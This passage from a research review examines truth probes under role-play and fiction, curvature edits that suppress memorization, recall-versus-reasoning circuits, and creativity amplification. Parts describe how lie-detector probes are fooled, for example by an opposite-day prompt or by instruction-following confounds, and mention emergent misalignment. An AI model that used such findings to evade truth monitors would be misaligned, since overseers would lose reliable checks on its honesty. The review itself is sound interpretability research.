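Probes attracted interest because they sometimes disagree with the model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) gives the example of a model that answered yes when asked whether Sting is a police officer, even though a probe could read the right answer from its activations. In most such disagreements, either the model or the probe was uncertain, so they are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the example suggests.

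True statements are also usually more probable as text than false ones, and they are what a well-behaved assistant would say. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth conflicts with one of these properties. In one test, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer came in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, a standard truth probe scored the correct answer above the wrong one only 7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it was evidently detecting whether the answer followed the instructions. The same probe scored the correct answer higher 98% of the time when the wrong answer was the more probable text, but only 62% of the time when the prompt described a character who held a false belief. Every earlier probe the researchers tried failed at least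 one of their three tests.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to occur alongside other true ones, so telling true statements from false ones helped the model predict what came next. If larger models learn the direction for the same reason, it may partly represent the reliability of the surrounding text, which is low in a novel. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context moved statements along such directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

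### After a role-play and after a story

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth scores stay the same as a conversation develops. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a classifier on the activations at "Yes" or "No". The training questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space.

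A trivial prompt fooled their first classifier. When the user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the wrong answers moved to the "factual" side. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, to find a direction that an instruction to reverse answers would not affect. They summarised the results as a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

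where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the right and wrong answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means that the wrong answers look more factual than the right ones.

The researchers then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Both conversations turned the margin negative for questions on their own topic but left it roughly the same for general questions. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way, falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the chakra conversation and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

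Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after a user asked for science fiction and received a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model, also called Gemma, becomes conscious. The role Gemma was playing seems to have mattered more than the topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

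The contrast is based on two stories and a few conversations, each with its own questions. The researchers also took their measurements after the story had ended, when the user was asking ordinary questions again. The result is good evidence that Gemma doesn't carry a story's premises into its later answers, but it doesn't show how Gemma represents the claim that people live inside the sun while writing it. The effect of role-play may also depend on model size, since it was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

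### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used historical characters to test Llama 3.3 70B, then repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. For each of 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They wrote another 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

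They induced the characters in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model in several stages from a written account of the character's voice and worldview

For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The examples here were mostly bad medical advice.

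The system prompt made Llama identify as the character in 100% of tests, fine-tuning in 98%, and 32 examples in the prompt in only 50%. With all four methods, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher on the probe than falsehoods the character would have rejected. The gap, in raw probe units, was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for the examples, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training. With the first three methods, both groups' scores fell, but those of the believed falsehoods fell less. The believed falsehoods did not move into the range of true statements.

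To compare the trained models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

They also tested behaviour by presenting a false claim as the model's own statement and challenging it, then separately asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in rescaled score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
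|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models defended the claims even less often with prompts or in-context examples than after fine-tuning on in-character answers. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so the low rates don't mean that they had stopped role-playing. In Qwen, scores rose in the same order, by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

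The last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others because it covers different falsehoods. Its score rose for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, but hardly changed for neutral statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also partly measure plausibility. After fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43, nearly halfway to true, but training contributed only 0.05 of that. Claims that once convinced educated people presumably sound more plausible than other false claims, whoever the model is pretending to be.

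Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a prompt changes what a model says but hardly affects its truth scores because the model already contains Darwin as a role, which the prompt merely selects. The role governs the answers, while the model's knowledge of modern physics stays the same. This is plausible, because a model can learn that Victorians believed in the aether and also learn that they were wrong. It needs the first fact to play Darwin well, but it can do so without losing the second. On this view, emergent misalignment has a deeper effect than a prompt because it changes the model's associations between harm, authority and truth.

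The training content may also explain part of the difference. All 15 characters received the same 300 fine-tuning questions, such as one about a smell that brings back a memory, so few answers can have taught Darwin's scientific errors. Open Character Training started from a description of each character's worldview. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model, which goes beyond performing a role on request.

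### Why the two role-play studies differ

Role-play reversed truth scores in Gemma but barely raised them in Llama. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

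Von Klinski and colleagues ran a more direct test on 8,916 answers that three models generated. The models played either a helpful assistant or one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers then placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the prompt. Several earlier probes did worse than chance. The researchers also trained a new probe on examples in which the correct answer disobeyed an instruction. In Llama, this probe scored the true answer above the false one 98% of the time, and it averaged above 90% in both Gemma models. It did worst on the fictional characters.

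Even when a prompt told the models to play a wizard, their activations still separated the truth from the wizard's version of it. As with any probe result, this doesn't prove that the models use the distinction.

One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also used, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. But von Klinski and colleagues used short prompts and single questions, and kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. Lampinen and colleagues used longer conversations, on topics where Gemma got 14% to 22% of the questions wrong from the start. A long role-play may change representations that a short one leaves intact, especially where the model's knowledge is unreliable. The opposite-day training may also have failed to fully separate truth from what the current speaker would say.

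Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoided training a truth probe by using a refinement of the logit lens to convert middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into words. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". The count averaged 0.534 after a false fact in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one. When the model went along with the false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact. For new false facts in the prompt, the count fell to 0.013. As in the role-play experiments with Llama, a falsehood in the prompt left signs that it was false, and certain kinds of training removed those signs.

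### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

Fiction also contains statements about things that don't exist, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Bikini Bottom may appear many times in a model's training data. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared such familiar fiction with statements about invented names, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. They tested 21 open models on places, medical treatments and the meanings of words.

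In the behavioural test, they put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt and then asked whether a real, true statement was true, false or neither. They measured

$$\text{retraction rate} = \frac{\text{true statements accepted without the 100 but not with them}}{\text{true statements accepted without the 100}}.$$

For places, invented names produced median retraction rates of 51% and 53%, depending on how the researchers constructed the names, compared with 27% for fiction. For word meanings, the rates were 49% and 67%, compared with 34% for fiction. Familiar fiction disturbed the models' judgments less, as one would expect if they had already learned to treat Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon.

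However, an answer of "neither" counted as a retraction, so the retractions might simply mean that a hundred lines about places like Norminsk made "neither" look like a suitable answer. Dies and colleagues also had to infer which statements were familiar, because they couldn't inspect the training data.

They then retrained a truth probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, and checked whether it still accepted the real truths. The probe rejected fewer than 8% of the real truths in every domain, and the difference between fiction and invention was less consistent. We can't infer from these small effects how reading fiction alters a model's activations, because this version changed only the probe's labels and didn't put the fiction in the prompt.

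Models seem to have information about whether something is fictional, but they don't always use it. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often recognised an invented concept as unreal when asked directly, yet still answered questions about it. Training can also damage a model's ability to tell fact from fiction. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things like Hogwarts were real or fictional. Models trained in the usual way, on many documents asserting a single false fact, got worse at this, while the model trained to rely on facts in its prompt kept most of the ability.

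### A fictional mode, or one body of knowledge?

These results are more consistent with a single body of knowledge used under different framings than with a separate fictional mode. The real answer remained readable while models played characters who would deny it, and a story about life in the sun left Gemma's later truth scores almost unchanged. Yona and colleagues' search for entity cells also supports this view, since it found the same kind of neuron for Thor and Scooby-Doo as for real people. But framing can affect more than the final choice of words, since the longer role-plays reversed Gemma's truth scores. The features that Liu and colleagues linked to narrative could be part of this framing, but nobody has tested how they interact with truth scores or recall.

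An experiment to settle the question would test the same fact in several kinds of text. A model could name the capital of Australia in answer to a question, then write a scene in which a character correctly says "Canberra", and finally write a scene set in an alternative history where the prompt has made Sydney the capital. The Canberra scene is essential because it is fiction that contains the correct answer. Without it, an apparent difference in how the model processes fact and fiction might only be a difference between right and wrong answers.

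Researchers could then copy the activations at "Australia" from either scene into the plain question. If the model uses one body of knowledge, it should still output "Canberra", even with activations from the scene where the capital is Sydney. Researchers could also ablate the components that recall the capital in the plain question. If knowledge is shared, this should also stop the character in the first scene from giving the right answer, but it should affect the Sydney scene less because that answer is in the prompt. If fiction has a separate mode with its own route to the facts, the character should still say "Canberra", and ablating a different set of components should disrupt the character's answer without changing the answer to the plain question.

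## Can factual recall be removed while other abilities survive?

Researchers who try to remove factual recall from a language model usually check whether reasoning survives, and none of the main experiments asked a damaged model to write a story. The experiments are still relevant to creative generation because they test whether a model can lose facts and keep another demanding ability. If it can, storytelling might survive too, except for the parts of a story that depend on facts. A separate set of components for creative generation would be much less plausible if losing facts always ruined reasoning.

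### Ranking weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights a model uses to recite its training text. Their method tries to suppress memorized text in general, whereas edits to knowledge neurons target one fact or relation at a time. It ranks the parts of a weight matrix by how much a slight change to each part worsens the model's predictions over a large sample of text.

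Near the end of training, small changes to the weights $\theta$ mostly increase the loss. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in direction $d$, the increase is roughly

$$L(\theta + \varepsilon d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. The quantity $d^{\top} H d$ is the curvature in that direction. If it is high, a small change does a lot of harm.

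The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a matrix with ten million weights would need a hundred trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices. They ran OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, on about 20 million tokens. At each MLP weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $g$ on the output side, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each output. They then calculated two covariance matrices (without subtracting the means, as one usually would):

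$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}], \qquad H_W \approx G \otimes A$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are patterns in the input, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly its pattern appears on average. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are changes in the output, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to that change. Pairing $u_i$ with $v_j$ gives a component of the weight matrix that produces the change $u_i$ when the input contains the pattern $v_j$. The curvature of the loss along this component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, so a component ranks highly if its input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to its output.

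### Why memorization looks sharp for one example and flat on average

Earlier researchers had linked memorization to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues expected to find it in components with low curvature because they averaged curvature over many passages. A model relies on precise weights to recite one passage exactly, and a small change to them sharply increases the loss on that passage. Different passages rely on different weights, so the high curvature from any one passage becomes small in the average.

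Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each with its own direction in weight space. The curvature in that direction is 100 for its own passage and zero for the others, so the average over all the passages is 0.1. Now suppose a rule of grammar has a curvature of 1 for every passage, which gives an average of 1. For the passage that a direction serves, it is a hundred times as sharp as the grammar rule, but on average it is ten times as flat. (These numbers are invented.)

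The activations in OLMo fitted this explanation. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Both kinds of text activated both groups of directions, so the difference is one of degree.

### Keeping only the high-curvature components

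To edit the model, the researchers rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of these components and dropped the ones with low curvature:

$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

The researchers added components to the set $S$ in descending order of curvature until it accounted for 60% of the total. They did this for two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking needs no examples of memorized text, but they used such examples to choose the layers and the threshold.

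They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also used famous quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table compares their edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. The scores are percentages.

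| Test of OLMo-2 7B | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
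| True/false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

In the main comparison, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logic, 93–99% on questions with a source text, 74–86% on facts from memory, 66–74% on maths and 3–16% on recitation. The two versions of TriviaQA are the most useful for isolating recall because they differ mainly in whether the model can read the answer. The score fell by 13.2 points when the model had to recall the answer and by 4.0 points when it could read it.

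The arithmetic results show that the edit doesn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized such sums, or may need narrowly used weights to calculate precisely, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The edited model also became much worse at counting objects, although this requires no knowledge of the world beyond recognising the objects.

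The edit also did some general harm, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The paper compares the edit with other editing methods but not with the removal of random components. But general harm can't easily explain why logic scores held up or improved. The score on true/false expressions had plenty of room to fall, since guessing would give 50%.

The only evidence on creative writing is a handful of samples about fifty characters long. After "And they all lived happily", the edited model still wrote "ever after". Given the witches' line "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of continuing with the line about the cauldron. The model is still fluent in these samples, but they are too short to show whether it can develop a plot.

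### Rare facts suffered most

The edit removed some facts much more readily than others. On a set of questions about 26 relations, the most common ones, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest, fell by 78% of its original value. (The ordering by frequency is approximate, and it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.)

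Other results also suggest that a good deal of factual knowledge survived the edit. Merullo and colleagues tested the model on OpenBookQA's science questions with and without the relevant fact. Without it, the model had to rely on what it knew, and the edit lowered its score only from 80.4% to 80.0%. The score on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, which often requires knowing which sport an athlete plays, fell only from 84.0% to 83.2%. OpenBookQA's multiple-choice format may also have helped, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

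This pattern weakens the case that the edit targets recall specifically. In Bullinaria's simulations of small networks, frequent items also survived longest under general damage that was not aimed at memory. The results fit a division between widely used and narrowly used weights better than one between recall and reasoning. Recitation and rare facts depend on narrowly used weights, but so does arithmetic, while well-known facts appear to depend more on widely used ones.

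### Separate pathways in the press

Gülen (2025) reported in the Dataconomy news article *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased* that Goodfire's researchers had isolated memorization and reasoning pathways and shown "a clear separation" between them. Gülen also wrote that models lost 97% of their ability to recite training data. That figure is correct for the training passages, but the loss on quotations was 84%, and the article's description of "pathways" goes further than the paper.

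Merullo and colleagues describe memorization as hard to pinpoint and "likely highly distributed". Goodfire's plain-language explanation of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, also leaves open whether memorization belongs to any particular layer or attention head. The memorized passages share a region of the curvature ranking. Each component in that ranking is a pattern of weights that can extend across a whole matrix, so the same neurons can be involved in both the components the researchers removed and the ones they kept.

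A second edit in the paper makes it even less certain where the model stores its memories. The researchers removed the weakest parts of a weight matrix using singular value decomposition, which ranks parts by size and ignores curvature. This edit, applied mainly to layer 21, reduced recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, almost the same as the curvature edit in layers 23–25. As with the editing experiments on GPT-J, an edit that works in one layer doesn't show that the model stores its memories there.

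The researchers do not claim to have erased anything permanently, and they expect that memorized text will tend to resurface after further training. Methods that isolate memorization during training might avoid this. When the researchers shifted the starting point of the prompt, the average length of text that the edited model recited exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

There is also evidence that memorization can depend on reasoning mechanisms. *Reason to Rote* (2025) draws this conclusion from models that learned wrong answers to reasoning problems. The models memorized these answers by combining inputs and intermediate results, not by building a lookup table from problems to answers. In one case study, memorization slightly shifted existing patterns of neuron activity. However, wrong answers to reasoning problems are an unusual thing to memorize, so the finding may not apply to facts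 such as the names of capital cities.

Two later papers, *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026), confine edits or further training to low-curvature directions, where changes should do little harm to the model's other abilities. This only requires that those directions matter little for most text, whether or not they store memories.

### Recall circuits and reasoning circuits

The 2025 study that reported separate circuits for recall and reasoning seems to show that either ability can be selectively impaired, which the curvature edit does not. Its abstract reports selective losses of up to 15% in factual accuracy, and losses of comparable size in reasoning, in more than one model family.

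The body of the paper supports much less than this. Its limitations section says that all the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that technical problems limited the ablation of attention heads. Its conclusion describes the causal evidence for the heads as inconclusive. The detailed results are mostly correlational and come from a narrow set of geographical facts and simple two-step questions.

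The researchers compared how each part of the model behaved on the two kinds of question. They classified 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall, most of them between layers 3 and 15, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning. They used five statistics to describe how widely each attention head spreads its attention, and counted a head as specialised if at least three of these differed strongly between the two kinds of question. Of the 784 heads, they classified 239 as specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 for a mixture.

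Labelling three-quarters of all heads as specialised doesn't narrow the search much. The differences were also very large, averaging 6.83 standard deviations. A simpler explanation might be that the two kinds of question differed in length or wording, which would change how widely a head can spread its attention regardless of its role in recall.

About 31% of neurons responded differently to the two tasks, including 63% of those in layer 4, and the 50 most selective kept their preference across different subsets of the questions. But this difference in activity is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that recall would fail without those neurons. The abstract describes the neuron-level effects as less robust than those for layers and heads, and attributes this to neurons that respond to several things.

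### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that would shift a model between reasoning and remembering, rather than trying to remove anything. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families.

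To get two sets of questions to compare, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each question in the MMLU-Pro exam from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (strictly multi-step reasoning), and they divided the questions at 0.5. They then took the difference between the mean activations of the reasoning and memory questions at each question's last token. The resulting direction also separated other benchmarks they had labelled as reasoning or memory, including some in other languages. Programming tasks fell near the boundary. In Llama, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with its GPT-4o score.

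Part of this correlation may come from numerals. The instructions told GPT-4o to add 0.5 to the score of any question that contained numerical values, which could move it most of the way to the reasoning side. The other reasoning benchmarks consisted of maths problems, so they also contained many numbers. Three of the researchers scored 100 questions themselves and largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

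The paper gives two examples of memory questions whose activations in Llama wrongly fell on the reasoning side. One is about the speed of a "4-G" network and the other is about a sound wave with frequency "4f". Both contain a numeral, which is weak evidence that the direction partly detects numbers.

Hong and colleagues then steered the models along this direction at one layer. They pushed the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions, and chose the steering strength using separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering.

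| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The large gains are on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that the researchers used to find the direction. PopQA is the most direct test of factual recall of these tests, and scores on it rose by only 0.8 to 2.2 points. So the direction doesn't seem to help the models recall many facts that they would otherwise miss.

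OLMo's scores were also oddly low before any intervention. It solved 11.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 67.5% in Merullo and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2 7B. Hong and colleagues stopped each answer after 200 tokens, which may explain some of the gap. If the models were failing for reasons such as format or length, steering could have raised their scores by changing how they answered.

Another test used 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted their GPT-4o score. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from zero to 21%. Accuracy could not fall, because the researchers had selected only wrong answers. Guessing at random would have raised it to about 10%, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question.

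The best evidence comes from varying the strength of the push. Accuracy on maths problems rose as Hong and colleagues pushed harder towards reasoning, while accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro rose as they pushed towards memory. Pushing towards memory also lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new numbers and other details, than on the original problems. They take this as a sign that the models had seen some of the originals in training and could partly solve them from memory.

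These opposite effects make the direction a possible control, but it is unclear how far the approach extends. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) studies a related direction that indicates whether a model's arithmetic reasoning is correct. A simple classifier could detect correctness from the activations, but steering along the direction brought no consistent improvement. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but points out that an analysis of a single model can't show whether the direction stays the same after further training. A developer who used it as a control might have to find it again each time the model changed.

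### Do these results add up to a double dissociation?

The three main studies differ on where recall takes place. The curvature edit worked in layers 23–25 of 32, while the circuit study linked recall mostly to layers in the first half of Qwen. Hong and colleagues' direction doesn't identify particular components, since the residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers. The disagreement may be partly superficial, because an edit to late layers could stop the model from putting a fact into words even if early MLP layers retrieve it, as causal tracing suggests. Merullo and colleagues also chose the layers for their curvature edit by how well it suppressed recitation, and factual recall may depend on different layers.

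None of the three studies demonstrates a double dissociation. The circuit study claims one, but its ablations don't support it. Hong and colleagues moved performance in both directions by adjusting one control, which shows that recall and reasoning can compete but not that each has its own components. Merullo and colleagues showed half of the pattern. Their method is unlikely to show the other half, because removing the high-curvature components would damage what most text relies on and so would presumably impair recall as well.

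Merullo and colleagues' full results do show a crossover between the two edits. The curvature edit lowered the PopQA score by 20.9 points and the score on a test of natural adjective order by 4.4, while BalancedSubnet lowered them by 2.8 and 18.4. The amount of damage alone can't explain this reversal. But it is one of the most striking of dozens of possible comparisons, and knowing the order of adjectives isn't reasoning. BalancedSubnet also often makes the model repeat a word such as "measure" when it meets memorized text, so some of its failures may have nothing to do with grammar.

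Researchers have separated abilities more cleanly on narrower tasks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares reporting a colour with using a rule to draw a conclusion from it. In Qwen2.5-3B, one set of directions controlled the reported colour but not the conclusion, and another set did the reverse. The separation was partial in Falcon3, where the directions for reporting also changed the conclusion 49% of the time and those for reasoning changed the reported colour 29% of the time. Pythia-2.8b couldn't apply the rule, so the test gave no result for that model.

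Separability also varied between models in a test of factual recall. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies components that a model uses across several text-judging tasks, ablates them, and measures recall on a fill-in-the-blank version of PopQA. As a control, it ablates a random set of components of the same size and type. In the Gemma-3 family, removing the judgement components harmed recall more than removing random ones, and the damage came through the MLP layers. The other model families showed no extra damage.

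## Can creativity be raised without lowering factual accuracy?

To find out whether facts and creativity depend on the same components, researchers can damage a model's recall, or they can make the model more creative and check whether it gets more facts wrong. In the most direct test of the second kind, accuracy fell by a few percentage points. But other methods have raised creativity scores with no obvious loss of accuracy, so greater creativity probably doesn't always make a model less accurate. None of these studies compares factual recall with the quality of whole stories. They measure creativity with tasks such as listing unrelated words, finding unusual uses for objects or giving varied trivia answers, and some test exam performance or faithfulness to a supplied text instead of recall.

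### Finding and amplifying creative weights

*CreativityNeuro* presents a way to make a model more creative by changing its weights without training. It adapts an earlier method, MathNeuro, which amplifies the weights a model uses for mathematics. The researchers tested the new method on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The method starts from a set of ten creative prompts and ten non-creative ones, and the researchers wrote six such sets. The shortest contrasts instructions like "Surprise me" with instructions like "Be precise". In another, a creative prompt asks for the first line of a story that makes the reader question reality, and a non-creative one asks for the first line of a conventional mystery novel. Both ask for fiction, so with this set the researchers were looking for what makes an idea unusual, whereas Liu and colleagues looked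 for what makes a text a story.

The model reads the prompts but doesn't have to answer them. Each weight $W_{ij}$ connects an input $j$ to an output $i$, and its importance for a set of prompts is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{tokens}} |W_{ij}|\,|x_j|,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of input $j$ at a given token. In each layer, the researchers took the top fraction $\rho$ of weights on the creative prompts and discarded any that were also in the top fraction on the non-creative prompts. They multiplied the remaining weights by $1 + \alpha$.

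As an invented example, suppose a weight is −0.4, and its input's activity adds up to 10 over the creative prompts and 2 over the others. Its scores are then 4.0 and 0.8. If the cut-off is 3 for both scores, the weight counts as creative, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 changes it to −0.6.

A weight has the same value for every prompt, so its rank can differ between the two prompt sets only because of differences in input activity. The score does not measure how the weight affects the output, so the method could label a weight that suppresses unusual ideas as creative and strengthen it. The method therefore has to be judged by what the modified models produce.

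### Word lists and human ratings

The researchers first used the Divergent Association Task, with lists of ten nouns. They kept the first seven valid words, represented each as a vector $v$, and calculated the average distance between them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr), \qquad n = 7.$$

The researchers then converted each score to a percentile using results from 9,297 people. The modified models averaged the 94th percentile, and the largest improvement was 14 percentile points. Unmodified models averaged the 88th percentile when shown examples of creative prompts. Activation steering did about as well as changing the weights, but the researchers had to build the steering vector from word lists they had already scored.

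These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried at least 96 combinations of prompt set, $\rho$ and $\alpha$ on each model and kept the one that did best on this same test. Choosing the settings this way requires scored word lists, although the researchers describe the method as needing no behavioural data.

Part of the improvement comes from less repetition. Each unmodified model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of the words it produced, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. Amplifying the creative weights lowered that share by about ten percentage points.

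The human ratings are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to choose the settings. Models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects (the Alternative Uses Test) and invented challenges for a game show. The researchers recruited 720 people, half to rate answers from models with modified weights and half to rate answers from models with activation steering. Each person rated five answers from a modified model and five from the original, without knowing which were which.

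Changing the weights raised ratings on the Alternative Uses Test by an average of 0.36 standard deviations for originality and 0.43 for surprise. On the game-show challenges, ratings rose by 0.40 for originality and 0.24 for overall creativity. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The suggested uses also became less useful. One modified model proposed hollowing out a book and gluing strips of wood inside to make a giant marimba. People rated this idea well above their average rating for originality and surprise, but below it for usefulness.

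The researchers consider this loss predictable, because more original answers were already less useful in the unmodified models, with a correlation of −0.49. But if a creative idea has to be useful as well as new, the models may not have become more creative, and may only have moved further towards novelty along an existing trade-off. To check this, they measured how much of the combined space of possible originality, surprise and usefulness ratings the answers covered. The modified models covered 15.2% more of it, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.18$).

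### The cost in exam accuracy

The ratings don't show whether the models had become less accurate, because an idea for using a paperclip can be useless without being false. To test accuracy, the researchers gave each model 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Amplifying the creative weights lowered accuracy by an average of 3.13 percentage points, or about 16 questions in 500.

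To protect the weights that matter for the exam, they then added 20 MMLU questions to the non-creative prompts and selected the creative weights again, excluding any weight in the top fraction for those questions. This roughly halved the number of weights to amplify. Accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points, although it should have recovered if divergent thinking and exam knowledge depended on separate weights. The score for unrelated words rose by another 1.33 percentile points. The researchers conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are "non-separable in weight space".

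The evidence partly supports this. The weights that remained after the second selection raised one score and lowered the other, as expected if both abilities used them. Superposition also makes such sharing plausible. But the additional drop of 0.71 points amounts to three or four questions in 500, so the result is stronger evidence that the protection failed to help than that it made things worse.

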